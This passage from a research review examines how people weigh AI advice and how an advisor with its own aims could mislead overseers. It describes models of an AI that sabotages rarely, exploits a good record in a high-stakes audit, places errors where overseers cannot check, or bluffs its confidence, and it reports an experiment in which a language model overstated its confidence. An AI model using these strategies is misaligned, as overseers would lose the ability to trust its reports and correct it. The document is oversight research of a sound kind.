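The arguments seem to have worked mainly by making people more cautious. Those who had read them moved less toward the AI's answer, and Recchia and colleagues found no sign that this caution was greater when the AI was wrong. That looks like a uniform discount, but a uniform discount should also cause a matching loss of accuracy when the AI was right, and they found none. The comparison on wrong answers was exploratory, and each person had only one question where the AI was wrong, so it is hard to say whether the discount was uniform.

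Some people caught the AI's errors by questioning it. In 72 conversations, the person ended up right even though the AI had answered wrongly when asked directly. In 20 of these, the AI gave the right answer during the conversation. In 40, the person got the AI to contradict itself or pieced together the right answer from its replies. Questioning works on a model that makes inconsistent mistakes, but it won't expose one whose mistakes are consistent with each other.

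### Research that made people surer of wrong answers

The second study gave people much more time and better tools. Over several weeks, 106 freelancers each worked through 48 questions on the same subjects. For each question, they read a written answer from GPT-4, an older OpenAI model, and then researched it online for about 20 minutes. The answers were again right 75% of the time. Half the freelancers also got a list of AI-written questions to guide their research.

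The guided group got 73% right and the other group 74%, so the guidance didn't help, and neither group beat the AI. Low-quality guidance may be part of the reason, since experts thought only about 40% of the suggested questions would lead a non-expert in a useful direction.

Participants rated how likely each answer was to be correct before seeing the AI's answer, after reading it, and again after doing their research. On average, the research made them more confident in the AI's answer, even when it was wrong. The same happened in a second wave of participants, who earned $15 for every right answer. Recchia and colleagues suggest that people became surer of the AI's conclusion whenever they found support for any of the claims in its explanation, but an explanation of a legal case can be mostly correct and still reach the wrong verdict.

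That is plausible, but the study doesn't rule out another explanation. The web may be misleading on the questions the AI got wrong, so research would make people surer of the wrong answer whether or not they had seen the AI's. To distinguish the two explanations, researchers would need to compare how confidence changes on the same questions among people who never see the AI's answer.

Ten other people answered the questions without seeing any AI output and got 73% right, about the same as the people with AI help. Two of them scored 90% and 88%, higher than all 106 participants in the main study, while two others scored 50% and 58%. The group was very small and the researchers hadn't assigned people to it at random, so this result doesn't show that AI help is worthless.

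It does suggest what people may lose by reading the AI's answer first. Suppose people research the questions alone, are right 73% of the time, and make errors that are independent of the AI's. They would agree with the AI on about 62% of the questions, and 89% of those shared answers would be right. Where they disagreed, the AI would be right only about half the time, so an overseer could use disagreement to find the answers that needed more work. If people read the AI's answer first and it influences their research, their agreement is much weaker evidence that the answer is right.

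### A second look at a more hopeful result

These findings contrast with those of an influential earlier study. In 2022, Bowman and colleagues found that people who could question an AI model did better than either the model alone or people alone. They used two sets of questions, one testing factual knowledge and the other testing comprehension of long texts. They suggested that people had succeeded partly by cross-examining the model.

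Recchia and colleagues reanalyzed the conversations and found little support for that explanation on the factual questions. People who sent the model more than one message were less likely to answer correctly. Conversations that led to a right answer averaged 4.5 messages from the person, and those that led to a wrong answer averaged 5.6. In a repeat of the experiment, the averages were 3.6 and 5.8.

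They propose that people simply used their own answer when they knew it and otherwise accepted the model's. People who do this can score higher than the model, and higher than they would unaided, without being able to judge the model's arguments. This works only as long as people know things the model doesn't, and there will be fewer of those things as models improve.

This account explains why Recchia and colleagues' own participants failed to beat the AI. The researchers had chosen subjects that most participants knew little about, and people who were right only 55% of the time had few good answers of their own to keep. But the message counts don't prove the account, because hard questions probably lead to both longer conversations and more mistakes. The account also doesn't explain the results on long texts, where the number of messages was unrelated to accuracy.

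### What made the difference

The fact-checking study succeeded where the others mostly failed, partly because the AI's confidence identified a group of sentences on which people were more accurate than the AI. Across Xu and colleagues' wider range of questions, confidence mostly identified questions that were hard for everyone, and on deception it did not identify any distinct group. Recchia and colleagues' participants had no confidence scores and had to look for signs of error in the AI's answers. Good calibration on one kind of task therefore doesn't guarantee that routing by confidence will work on another.

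People also need something to contribute. In Bowman and colleagues' study, they probably contributed knowledge that the model lacked. The fact-checking raters were not experts, but they may have had better access to information, because the AI saw short extracts from web pages, whereas they could open the pages. Combining several raters' verdicts also removed some of their individual errors. In the deception transcripts, people seem to have contributed their familiarity with how people manipulate each other. Newer AI systems can read whole pages and may recognize more kinds of manipulation, so none of these advantages is permanent.

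Seeing the AI's verdict also matters, although the evidence is less direct. In Jain and colleagues' fact-checking study, less experienced raters were more accurate when they were given quotes from the web without a verdict. In Recchia and colleagues' study, participants read the AI's answer and then searched the web themselves, and the evidence they found made them more confident in the answer whether it was right or wrong. The two studies used different questions, AI systems and participants, so something other than the verdict may explain the different results. But within the fact-checking study, where little else differed between the groups, raters who saw verdicts and reasoning were much more likely to repeat the AI's mistakes.

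None of these studies used an assistant that was trying to mislead the rater. Some transcripts in Xu and colleagues' study came from deceptive systems, but a different AI helped people judge them. When researchers instructed an AI to argue for a wrong answer, people also saw its case for the right one. This limitation matters most for the finding that showing people evidence alone is safe. The fact-checker selected quotes in an attempt to get the answer right. An assistant with other aims could show only genuine quotes and still leave out the one that would change the rater's mind.

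## Theory of an advisor with its own aims

The formula for the best weight on honest advice assumes that the advisor is trying to be right and that its errors average out to zero. A *strategic advisor* instead chooses what to say to bring about a decision it prefers. An AI system might become one because its training rewarded sales, engagement or approval, or because it acquired aims nobody intended.

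How well discounting protects the overseer depends on how the advisor misleads. The advisor might sabotage a few cases at random, push every answer in the same direction, stay honest until a case is important enough, or make its errors where the overseer can't check.

### Rare sabotage

Suppose the overseer's error variance is σJ² and the advisor's is σA² when it is honest. With probability e, the advisor shifts its answer by a distance D, up or down with equal chance. The shifts cancel out on average, so the advice is still unbiased, but its average squared error rises by eD². Inverse-variance weighting then gives

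best weight on the advice = σJ² / (σJ² + σA² + eD²)

If both variances are 1 and there is no sabotage, the best weight is one half. If the advisor sabotages 1% of cases by a distance of 10, eD² is 0.01 × 100 = 1, and the best weight falls to one third. People typically give advice about this much weight in laboratory experiments. Because D is squared, a few very bad answers can justify heavily discounting all the advisor's answers.

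Discounting all advice equally is still a crude defense here. With these variances, an honest advisor's estimate would almost never differ from the overseer's by more than 5, so the overseer could average the two as usual when they are within 5 of each other and ignore the advice otherwise. The table compares the average squared error of the three policies.

| Policy | Honest cases | Sabotaged cases | All cases |
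|---|---|---|---|
| Always give advice half the weight | 0.50 | 25.5 | 0.75 |
| Always give advice a third of the weight | 0.56 | 11.7 | 0.67 |
| Half the weight, but ignore advice more than 5 away | 0.50 | 1.0 | 0.51 |

The cutoff removes nearly all the harm with almost no loss of accuracy. An advisor that knew about it could keep its false answers within 5 of the overseer's estimate, but could then move the final answer by at most 2.5. The cutoff works because the overseer is as accurate as the honest advisor. People who know little gain a lot from distant advice, as Yaniv's less knowledgeable students did, and a cutoff would remove those gains.

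Rare sabotage might also explain why people discount advice from strangers who mean them no harm. Jaquiery's thesis chapter *Sensitivity of advice-taking to context* tests this idea with simulated populations of 1,000 agents that evolve over 100 generations. Each agent makes 60 estimates in its lifetime and combines each one with another agent's advice. Agents with smaller errors tend to leave more offspring, which inherit the weight their parent gave its own estimates. Occasionally an advisor gives an answer on the opposite side of the truth from its real estimate, exaggerated by three times the advisor's typical error.

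When 0.6% to 0.9% of advice was misleading in this way, agents evolved to give their own estimates 70% to 80% of the weight, much as people do in experiments. Most agents never received any bad advice. Discounting also evolved without any deceit, for instance when advice was about 30% noisier than the agents' own estimates.

The simulated agents could protect themselves only by discounting all advice equally, because they got no feedback, couldn't tell one advisor from another, and didn't consider whether advice was plausible. Jaquiery concedes that people might notice such extreme advice, in which case subtler deception would have to be more common to have the same effect. The result also depends on how agents reproduce. If only the single best agent had offspring, that agent would probably be one that trusted advice completely and happened never to be misled.

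The simulations also don't confirm the formula. At these settings, the formula gives a best weight of only about 53% on one's own estimate, so something else in the set-up must have pushed the evolved weights so high. The simulations make it plausible that a habit of discounting could evolve, but they are a poor guide to how much discounting a given rate of sabotage justifies.

### A steady push in one direction

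If an advisor always overstates by the same known amount, the overseer should subtract that amount and then weight the corrected advice as usual. Giving the uncorrected advice less weight leaves part of the bias in the final estimate and wastes some of the advisor's information.

The advisor may also adapt to the overseer by exaggerating more when its advice gets less weight. Suppose the overseer always gives advice a weight of w, and the advisor wants the final estimate to be b higher than honest advice would make it. Each unit of exaggeration raises the final estimate by w, so the advisor exaggerates by b/w. To raise the estimate by 10 units, it overstates by 30 if the weight is one third and by 60 if the weight is one sixth. The final estimate is 10 units too high in both cases, but the more skeptical overseer also makes less use of whatever the advisor knows.

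*Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* works out the same problem for an advisor that wants the final estimate to reach a particular value. If a person's own estimate is 100 and they give advice a third of the weight, an advisor that wants them to settle on 140 recommends 220. The advisor doesn't have to know the person's weight from the start. *Learning to Persuade a Biased Receiver* (2026) studies an advisor that starts out not knowing a person's fixed way of updating their beliefs and learns about it over repeated rounds.

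In the model, asking a second AI for its opinion has no effect if the advisor can predict both that the person will ask and what the second AI will answer. Suppose the second AI also says 100, and the person gives that answer half the total weight. The advisor raises its recommendation to 340, and the person still ends up at 140.

The advisor can't hit its target every time if it doesn't know whether the person will ask. If the person asks two times out of three, the advisor's best recommendation is 260. The person then settles on about 127 after asking and 153 after not asking. If the truth is 100, the person's typical error (the square root of the average squared error) falls only from 40 to about 38, because the advisor's larger exaggeration adds more error whenever the person doesn't ask. A second AI whose answers the advisor can't predict makes the final estimate even harder for the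 advisor to control.

Making exaggeration costly works better. In one version of the model, the advisor pays a penalty that grows with the square of the distance between its recommendation and some benchmark. If the benchmark is 100, the same as the person's own estimate, and nobody asks a second AI, the advisor moves the person this share of the way to its target:

w² / (w² + κ)

Here κ is the size of the penalty relative to the advisor's loss from missing its target. With κ at one ninth, an advisor whose advice gets a weight of one third moves the person 20 of the 40 units it wants. If the person cuts the weight to one sixth, the advisor moves them only 8 units. So a uniform discount can protect people from a biased advisor, but only when the advisor can't exaggerate freely. Fines and audits could penalize exaggeration. The answer scale can also limit it, since an advisor that must answer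 between 0 and 100 can't recommend 220.

### When both sides anticipate each other

The overseer in these examples has a fixed habit, but a more sophisticated overseer would expect the exaggeration and correct for it. The advisor would then exaggerate more, and the overseer would correct more. In *Strategic Information Transmission*, a paper that founded a large literature in economics, Crawford and Sobel (1982) worked out where this ends. They looked for equilibria, in which neither side could do better by changing its behavior alone. In their model, messages cost nothing to send, and the receiver can't verify them.

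"Strategic Information Transmission" (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) shows that an advisor with its own aims reveals only which broad range the truth falls in. In the standard example, the truth is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The overseer wants a decision that matches it, and the advisor wants the decision to be higher by b. Each side's loss grows with the square of the distance between the decision and the one it wants. Exact reports can't be an equilibrium, because an advisor whose exact reports were believed would add b to them. Ranges can be stable because the advisor can exaggerate only by claiming the next range up, which may lead to a higher decision than it wants.

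With b = 0.05, at most three categories are possible. They run from 0 to 0.13, from 0.13 to 0.47, and from 0.47 to 1, and the overseer chooses the midpoint of the category the advisor names. If the truth is 0.4, the advisor would like a decision of 0.45. Naming the middle category leads to a decision of 0.30, which is closer to 0.45 than the 0.73 that results from naming the top one, so the advisor honestly names the middle category.

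Each category must be 4b wider than the one below it. For N categories to fit between 0 and 1, 2bN(N − 1) must be less than 1. Three categories are possible only if b is below about 0.083, and two only if b is below 0.25. If b is 0.25 or more, the advisor can't credibly communicate anything, and the overseer should ignore it. Even when b is smaller, there is always also an equilibrium in which the advisor's messages are meaningless and the overseer ignores them.

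At b = 0.05, the three available messages still remove about 81% of the overseer's uncertainty, measured as variance. At b = 0.2, there are two categories of very unequal size, which remove only 27%. In both cases the overseer should fully believe the category but give no weight to any more precise claim, which is a different kind of discount from moving part of the way toward a number.

In *Cheap Talk With Two-Sided Private Information*, Moreno de Barreda (2010) found that a biased advisor might reveal less when the decision maker (here, the overseer) has some information of their own.

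Current AI models don't seem to exploit this kind of game unprompted. In *Truthful AI Advisors*, Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues (2026) gave eight language models the role of the advisor and told them the true number, their bias and the payoffs. The models mostly reported the true number plus their bias, so an overseer with past records could subtract the bias to recover the true number.

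This is only mildly reassuring, because some models can produce the strategic answer when prompted. When the researchers told the models how many categories the theory allows, the four reasoning models named a correct one in 20% to 99% of their messages, depending on the model and the bias, while the others almost never did. The models also had no reason to give that answer in this experiment, because the simulated overseer learned to interpret each model's messages from past examples, and vagueness would have increased the model's own losses. Hasani Balyani and colleagues point out that their results don't show what the models would do when vagueness would benefit them.

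### A good record before an important case

Overseers often decide how far to trust an advisor by looking at its record. In *A Theory of Credibility*, Sobel (1985) models someone deciding whether to trust an advisor whose motives are uncertain. An advisor becomes credible by being accurate and useful, which gives even a badly motivated one a reason to behave well. But at some point a badly motivated advisor can benefit from exploiting that reputation.

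In a simple model, an advisor gains G by lying in a particular case and loses future influence worth V if it is caught. If it expects to be caught, it stays honest as long as G is less than V. Suppose it has given 1,000 honest answers, all in cases where G was small. If those cases were a random sample, statisticians would be 95% confident that it lies in fewer than about 0.3% of similar cases. That estimate doesn't apply to a case where G is larger than V, such as an audit that decides whether the developer deploys a new model. V is smaller if the advisor expects the overseer to replace it soon.

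AI advisors have other ways to get around a reputation system. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) notes that an AI agent can inflate its reputation by accepting only simple, low-risk tasks. *Tempting the Agent* (2026) draws on research showing that reputation disciplines sellers less when they can easily take on a new identity, as AI agents may be able to do. It argues that reputation sometimes needs to be backed by financial penalties.

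Raising the stakes gradually may help an overseer detect a badly motivated advisor while little is at risk, though a patient advisor can still wait until the stakes are higher before giving misleading advice. *Starting small to communicate* (Atakan, Koçkesen and Kubilay, 2020) studies a repeated game in which one side controls how much is at stake. In that game, the stakes start small and rise over time when the potential conflict of interest is large.

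Overseers who know which way a bad advisor would lean can discount only the advice that leans that way, rather than distrust everything the advisor says. *Political Correctness* (Morris, 2001) describes a decision maker who faces two equally likely possibilities. A good advisor shares the decision maker's aims, while a bad one always prefers the same answer. In the last round, when reputation no longer matters, a good advisor reports what it has seen and a bad one gives its preferred answer. If that answer is "safe", only a good advisor says "unsafe" in that round.

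Suppose a good advisor's information is right 90% of the time. When the advisor says a system is unsafe, the overseer should be 90% sure that it is, however suspicious they are of the advisor. When the advisor says "safe", the overseer's confidence should depend on the advisor's reputation. If there is a 90% chance that the advisor is good, the overseer should be about 83% sure that the system is safe, but if the chance is 50%, only 63% sure. The overseer can therefore discount only the "safe" advice, and can do so without knowing anything about the case.

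Before the last round, however, this suspicion gives good advisors a reason to mislead. Saying "safe" lowers an advisor's reputation even if the system turns out to be safe, because bad advisors say it more often. So a good advisor that wants people to listen in the future may call a safe system unsafe. Morris shows that if it cares enough about its reputation, its advice conveys no information. Judging advisors by their past advice can still be worthwhile, because it restrains bad ones and helps identify them, but whether these benefits outweigh the lost information depends on the case.

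### Errors where nobody can check

An overseer who can tell right advice from wrong usually does so by noticing clues, such as a source that doesn't support the claim. An advisor that knows what the overseer can check can avoid leaving such clues.

Suppose an overseer can check 80% of cases perfectly and 20% not at all, and an advisor is wrong in 5% of cases. If the errors are spread evenly, the overseer catches four out of five, and 1% of the final answers are wrong. If the advisor puts all its errors in the cases the overseer can't check, the overseer catches none, and 5% of the final answers are wrong. A quarter of the advice on those uncheckable cases is then wrong, but the overseer finds no mistakes in the other 80% and may conclude that the advisor is completely reliable.

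A uniform discount would not solve the problem, because three quarters of the uncheckable answers the overseer rejected would be right. The overseer would do better to check a random sample of the hard cases more thoroughly, perhaps by hiring a specialist or repeating the work from scratch. The sample needs to be random so that the advisor can't predict which cases the overseer will check this way.

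An advisor can also hide its errors by misreporting how confident it is. Confidence-based routing sends people the answers the AI reports with low confidence, so it would never send them a false answer that the AI deliberately reported with high confidence. *The Confidence Game* (Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti, 2026) models when an AI would do this. The AI earns a fee whenever a user delegates a task to it. It knows its chance of success and reports high or low confidence. The user has to delegate the task before finding out whether the AI will succeed.

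Honest reporting is not an equilibrium in this model. If the user believed every report, they would attribute a failure after a confident report to bad luck, so the AI would lose nothing by bluffing. Greater trust in the AI's honesty and ability can lead to more bluffing, because the user forgives failures more readily. Once its reputation is strong enough to survive a failure, the AI bluffs on every hard task, as long as the user delegates only after confident reports.

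Arghal and colleagues then put a language model in the AI's role and told it its true chance of success on each task. It claimed high confidence on 56% of the tasks it would probably fail. They also tested it on real mathematics questions, where it had to estimate its own accuracy. When the researchers simply asked for its confidence, 86.8% of the answers it gave with at least 90% confidence were right. That share fell to 74.0% when the model had an incentive to win the task. The gap between its average confidence in right and wrong answers also fell, from 0.285 to 0.139.

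The researchers calculated that the bluffing in the first experiment would eliminate 68% of the gains from an honest AI for a user who took the reports at face value. A user who knew exactly how often the AI bluffed, and responded perfectly, could have avoided only 29% of that loss. The rest was unavoidable because the AI gives the same report for many easy and hard tasks, so even a skeptical user can't tell them apart. These figures assume an idealized user, so they don't show how real people would respond.

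### When a mistake costs more than a right answer gains

Accuracy counts all errors equally, but wrongly approving a dangerous system may be far worse than wrongly delaying a safe one. Suppose that accepting the advice gains G if it is right and costs L if it is wrong, compared with rejecting it. If the advice is right with probability p, accepting is worthwhile when pG is greater than (1 − p)L, or

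p > L / (G + L)

If the harm is nine times the gain, the overseer should accept only when the probability is above 90%. If it is 99 times the gain, the threshold is 99%.

Arghal and colleagues apply a version of this rule to delegating work. Suppose a finished task is worth 10 to a user, who could do it at a cost of 3 or pay an AI 2 to try. If the AI succeeds, the user saves 1, but if it fails, they end up 9 worse off than if they had done the work themselves. They should therefore delegate only if the AI is more than 90% likely to succeed.

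The rule depends on the probability that the advice is right in the particular case, and an advisor's overall accuracy may be a poor estimate of this. Consider an advisor that is right 95% of the time when honest, and a case so important that a dishonest advisor would certainly lie. If the harm from following wrong advice is nine times the gain from following right advice, the overseer should follow the advice only if it is at least 90% likely to be right. With a 3% chance that the advisor is dishonest, the probability is 0.97 × 0.95, or about 92%, so the overseer should follow the advice. With a 6% chance, it falls to about 89%, and the overseer should reject the advice. A small suspicion that would hardly matter in everyday cases can therefore change the overseer's decision when the stakes are high.

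When losses are unequal and the overseer has a safe alternative, such as delaying the decision, rejecting a lot of correct advice can be the right policy, even though it makes the overseer less accurate than the advisor. If rejecting good advice is also very harmful, as it can be in medicine, L is smaller relative to G, so the threshold is lower.

### Replacing trust with checks

An overseer who can't estimate how likely an advisor is to lie may still be able to test its claim. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) proposes a way to do this based on interactive proofs from computer science. In an interactive proof, a powerful but untrusted prover tries to convince a weaker verifier, who asks questions that would probably expose a false claim. As the verifier, the overseer accepts a claim because it has passed enough checks, not because of the advisor's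 reputation or eloquence.

The main example is an AI that has drawn up a conference schedule and claims the schedule has no conflicts. Before any discussion, the organizer lists every requirement the schedule must meet, such as that a given speaker's two sessions don't overlap. The organizer then picks a requirement at random, asks the AI to point to the relevant entries, and compares them with the original records. If the list has J requirements and the schedule breaks at least one, each check has at least a 1/J chance of picking a broken one. The AI can't lower this chance by arguing well, because the list and the records are fixed.

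People make mistakes when they check, so the procedure allows for that too. If the organizer carries out each check correctly with probability at least c, whatever the AI does, a false claim passes a check with probability at most

1 − c/J

The organizer rejects a claim if it fails a single check. The chance that a false claim passes n checks is at most the maximum chance that it passes one, raised to the power n. The organizer accepts the claim once this bound falls below a chosen limit, such as 5%. Zhang and colleagues prove that the limit holds however the AI adapts its answers. The organizer can also follow up on anything suspicious, as long as some known share of the questions is random. If half are random, each passed check counts for about half as much.

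Such a guarantee can require a great many checks. With 100 requirements, a 5% limit and a 90% chance of carrying out each check correctly, the organizer needs 332 passed checks, while Zhang and colleagues assume a maximum of 20. Going through the whole list twice would take only 200 checks and miss a single broken requirement at most 1% of the time. Random checks save work only when a false claim is likely to fail many of them. If at least ten of the 100 requirements were broken, 32 checks would be enough.

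Long reviews are also hard on true claims, because a single slip by the AI or the organizer can lead to rejection. Even if the AI always answered adequately and the organizer carried out 99% of checks correctly, the procedure would need about 300 checks, and the proof would guarantee a true claim only about a 5% chance of acceptance. (The actual chance could be much higher, because not every slip makes a true claim fail.)

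Some mathematical claims are much easier to test. To check a claimed product of two large matrices (tables of numbers), a person can multiply both sides of the claimed equation by a random list of numbers and see whether the results match. A wrong product fails this test at least half the time. In an example with assumed figures for human reliability, five tests limit the chance of accepting a wrong product to 3.3% and accept a right one at least 91% of the time. Multiplying the matrices in full by hand would be an exact check, but the person is more likely to make a mistake, so the chance of accepting a wrong product could be as high as 6.2%.

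Most claims that overseers judge don't come with a complete list of requirements. "This agent's behavior is not suspicious" is hard to break into parts that would expose a false claim with a known probability, and if the AI writes the list, it can leave out the part that matters. The guarantee also covers only one review of one claim. If reviews were independent and each had at most a 5% chance of accepting a false claim, an AI that could revise and resubmit the claim 20 times might have up to a 64% chance of getting at least one version accepted.

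The human checker's reliability is the hardest figure to obtain. The proof requires a minimum reliability that holds for every check, including those where the AI gives accurate answers in a deliberately confusing form. An average success rate from an experiment wouldn't establish that minimum, and Zhang and colleagues have not yet tested the procedure with people.

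## Experiments with advisors who have reason to mislead

Models of strategic advice usually assume that the overseer knows the advisor's aims. In practice, people often know only that an advisor might gain by misleading them. In experiments that recreate this situation, people usually discount the advice, but seldom by the right amount.

### Rivals and suspects

Watson and Morgan (2024), in *Can epistemic vigilance explain the underuse of social information?*, had pairs of people answer the same questions online, one after the other. After a first attempt, the second player saw either the first player's advice or the answer the first player had actually given, which the researchers called spying. The payoffs rewarded some pairs for cooperating and others for competing, and were neutral for the rest. First players gave the least honest advice when the pair was competing, and second players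 were also least influenced then by what they saw. Second players preferred to spy when they had a choice.

People were therefore right to discount more when advisors were less honest, but whether they discounted by the right amount depends on how useful the competitors' advice still was. The lower overall influence also includes cases where people spied on competitors' own answers. Competitors had less reason to distort those answers than their advice, so people may have discounted some honest information.

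Another chapter of Jaquiery's thesis, *Behavioural responses to advice contexts*, tests the effect of suspicion alone. Participants dated historical events on a timeline and then saw an advisor's answer. A computer produced both advisors' advice the same way, by adding random error to the correct date. But participants read that one advisor would always do its best and that the other might sometimes try to mislead them. Before giving a final answer, they rated each piece of advice as honest, possibly deceptive or deceptive. They never learned the correct dates in this part of the experiment.

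In the first experiment, the 17 participants included in the analysis gave a weight of 0.60 to advice they rated honest and 0.18 to advice they rated deceptive. Even when they rated advice honest, they gave it less weight if it came from the suspect advisor (0.48) than if it came from the trusted one (0.67). In a second experiment with 46 people, the warning was about a whole group of advisors, and the corresponding weights were 0.44 and 0.55. People therefore discounted suspect advisors both by judging more of their advice deceptive and by giving less weight to the rest.

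Both discounts were too large for the advice participants actually received. Their first answers were off by 19 years on average in the first experiment and 15 in the second, while the advice was off by about 8 and 9. If the two sets of errors were independent and similarly distributed, the best weights on the advice were about 0.85 and 0.74. But participants couldn't know that the warning was unfounded, and nobody had told them how often the suspects would mislead them, so some extra discount was reasonable. Their way of spotting deception was less reasonable, because they rated advice as deceptive more often when it was far from their own answers, which were usually less accurate than the advice.

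Barneron and Yaniv (2023), in *Advice-Giving under Conflict of Interest*, studied how often advisors with a conflict of interest give selfish advice. They told online participants, who acted as advisors, that an anonymous recipient would choose between two face-down cards based only on their recommendation. One card paid the recipient 20 cents and the advisor 5 cents, while the other paid the recipient 6 cents and the advisor 10 cents. Even so, 69.6% of advisors recommended the card that was better for the recipient.

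The share fell to 45.2% when the researchers added a third card, worth 1 cent to the recipient and 10 to the advisor. Hardly anyone recommended the third card, but it seems to have made the selfish recommendation look less bad. People who imagined receiving the selfish advice also judged the advisor less harshly when there had been a third card.

These experiments didn't measure discounting, because no recipient acted on the advice. But the payoffs show that a recipient with no other information should have followed the advice every time, even when most advisors were recommending a card that was bad for the recipient. Following the advice would have earned an average of 15.7 cents with two cards, compared with 13 for choosing at random, and 12.2 cents with three cards, compared with 9.

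### When people learn of a conflict of interest

Regulators often require doctors, financial advisors and other professionals to disclose conflicts of interest, so that clients can take them into account. *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005) found that people generally don't discount biased advice enough, even when they know about the conflict. Cain's dissertation, which has the same main title, describes two experiments in detail.

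In the first experiment, some of the 147 students estimated the value of jars of coins after looking at them for ten seconds from about three feet away. The others examined the jars closely and advised the estimators. Some advisors earned more when the estimates were accurate, and others earned more when the estimates were too high. When estimators didn't know about this conflict, advisors overstated their own private estimates by $3.32 on average. When a note under the advice disclosed the conflict, advisors overstated them by $7.10. Estimators' average error was $5.14 without disclosure and $6.69 with it.

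This experiment is a poor test of how much people should have discounted the advice. Participants tended to undervalue the jars, so inflated advice was sometimes closer to the truth than honest advice would have been. The second experiment avoided most of this problem by using the sale prices of four real houses, which averaged about $190,000. Its 261 participants worked with the same partner for all four houses, and the advisors wrote out any disclosure by hand. The table leaves out a fourth group, whose advisors disclosed that they had no conflict.

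| | No conflict | Undisclosed conflict | Disclosed conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice minus the advisor's private estimate | $1,142 | $31,351 | $51,562 |
| Amount estimators took off the advice | $614 | $11,216 | $25,609 |
| Final estimate | $202,529 | $221,209 | $229,605 |
| Estimator's pay per house | $1.86 | $1.37 | $0.87 |

Disclosure made people discount the advice by about half of the average exaggeration, compared with about a third when they didn't know about the conflict. But advisors exaggerated so much more after disclosure that about $26,000 of the exaggeration remained, compared with $20,000 without disclosure. The rise in final estimates could be due to chance, but the fall in estimators' pay was statistically significant.

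Cain suggests two reasons disclosure made the advice worse. Advisors may exaggerate more because they expect people to discount their advice, as the theory of strategic advice predicts. They may also feel less guilty about misleading someone who has been warned. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2011), in *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect*, examined both mechanisms in later experiments.

People may struggle to correct for a misleading number even when nobody adjusts it to offset their discounting. Cain describes an experiment in which 112 students estimated quantities such as the US population after seeing a suggested figure that was 50% too high or 50% too low. Each student read that the suggestion came from someone trying to get a high answer, that it came from someone trying to get a low one, or that it was random. The suggestions strongly influenced the students' answers, and the warnings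 made no measurable difference.

Some later experiments found that disclosure helps, especially when people get feedback, advisors have a reputation to protect, or people can punish bad advice. Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, argue that these experiments made lying unrealistically obvious, because advisors knew a narrow range that contained the true value and any advice outside it was a lie. A doctor who takes a drug company's money and recommends its drug may sincerely believe in the drug, and the patient can't easily prove otherwise.

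The same problem arises when an AI assistant selects genuine quotations that favor one side. An overseer who is warned that the assistant may be biased still doesn't know what it left out or how much to correct for the bias.

### Testing AI advisors that argue for wrong answers

Researchers studying AI oversight use three main set-ups to test how people handle a misleading advisor. In consultancy, the experimenter assigns one advisor an answer to argue for, and in most experiments that answer is wrong half the time. In open consultancy, the advisor chooses which answer to defend. In debate, two advisors defend opposing answers and the overseer decides between them. Jones and colleagues used a form of assigned consultancy when they gave people chat advisors that were consistently wrong. Zhang and colleagues point out that a person deciding whether to accept one model's answer is also in a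 consultancy.

Consultancy is an unusually clean test of whether overseers can tell correct advice from incorrect advice when the assigned answer is wrong half the time. In 100 cases, an overseer who knows nothing about the subject and accepts 90% of the advice at random would accept 45 of the 50 correct answers and reject 5 of the 50 incorrect ones, for 50 right decisions. Accepting 30% at random also gives 50. Discounting all advice equally therefore can't help, and an overseer with no knowledge of the subject can beat 50% only by noticing which arguments are wrong.

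Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, introduced consultancy, with a single advisor, as a comparison for debate. Their 19 participants, most of them university debaters, answered hard questions about science-fiction stories. The advisors had read the story, but the overseers saw only the arguments and short, software-verified quotations. Overseers were right 74% of the time with a consultant and 84% with two debaters. Debates were also about a third shorter than consultancies.

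Genuine quotations did not prevent deception. Michael and colleagues attributed 52% of the errors in consultancy to consultants who had obscured the relevant evidence. In debate, an opponent could quote the missing passage, although 46% of the errors there occurred because the debater with the right answer had missed an important argument or piece of evidence. In another third, the overseer had ended the debate too early. (The researchers added consultancy partway through the project, so the comparison was not perfectly controlled.)

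When GPT-4 played the advisors, Michael and colleagues found no difference between debate and consultancy. They suggested that GPT-4 wasn't yet good enough at arguing or deceiving. Human advisors led to better results than GPT-4 in debate and worse results in consultancy, which suggested that debate would become more useful as AI models learned to argue better.

Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, tested this with AI advisors on the same kind of question. Human overseers were right 60% of the time without help, 78% with a consultant and 88% with debaters. To make the advisors more persuasive, the researchers generated up to 16 versions of an argument and had another model pick the one most likely to convince the overseer. They studied the effect of this selection with AI models as overseers.

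The selection raised overseers' accuracy in debate and lowered it in consultancy. It helped consultants arguing for wrong answers more than those arguing for right ones, so overseers became worse at telling them apart. In debate, both sides became more persuasive, but the side with the right answer gained more. A stronger advisor can therefore make an overseer less accurate if no opposing advisor responds to it.

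### Debate about subjects people have opinions on

The stories in these experiments were unfamiliar, so overseers had no opinions to defend. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, by Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), 68 people judged claims about COVID-19, a subject on which half held mainstream views and half held skeptical ones. They answered "true" or "false" before and after three rounds with two advisors (debate) or one (assigned consultancy), all of them OpenAI's GPT-4o. Accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% with debate and changed from 61.4% to 60.0% with assigned consultancy.

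The study also recorded whether each consultant was right, so it is possible to see how people handled advice that contradicted their first answer.

| Participants' prior views | Correct advice taken | Incorrect advice taken |
|---|---|---|
| Mainstream | 77.5% | 60.5% |
| Skeptical | 72.1% | 39.1% |
| All | 74.7% | 50.7% |

People could somewhat tell correct advice from incorrect (the overall figures correspond to a d′ of about 0.65), but the advice still made them less accurate because they accepted too much of it. The consultant contradicted a correct first answer in 140 sessions and an incorrect one in only 83, so people gained about 62 right answers by switching and lost about 71. With the same ability to tell correct advice from incorrect, they would have done best by accepting about 31% of the correct advice and 13% of the incorrect, for a net gain of about 8 right answers instead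 of a net loss of 9.

A general shift toward skepticism would therefore have helped these overseers, whereas studies with accurate AI advisors suggest the opposite. The consultants were right half the time, while the overseers were right about 61% of the time on their own. The best overall level of skepticism depends on the advisor's accuracy, which an overseer may not know when the advisor could be lying.

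Debate helped mainly by keeping people who started with the right answer from abandoning it. Participants with mainstream views gave up a correct answer in 8.6% of debates, compared with 22.9% of consultancies. Skeptical participants also did better after debate than after consultancy, but the difference could be due to chance.

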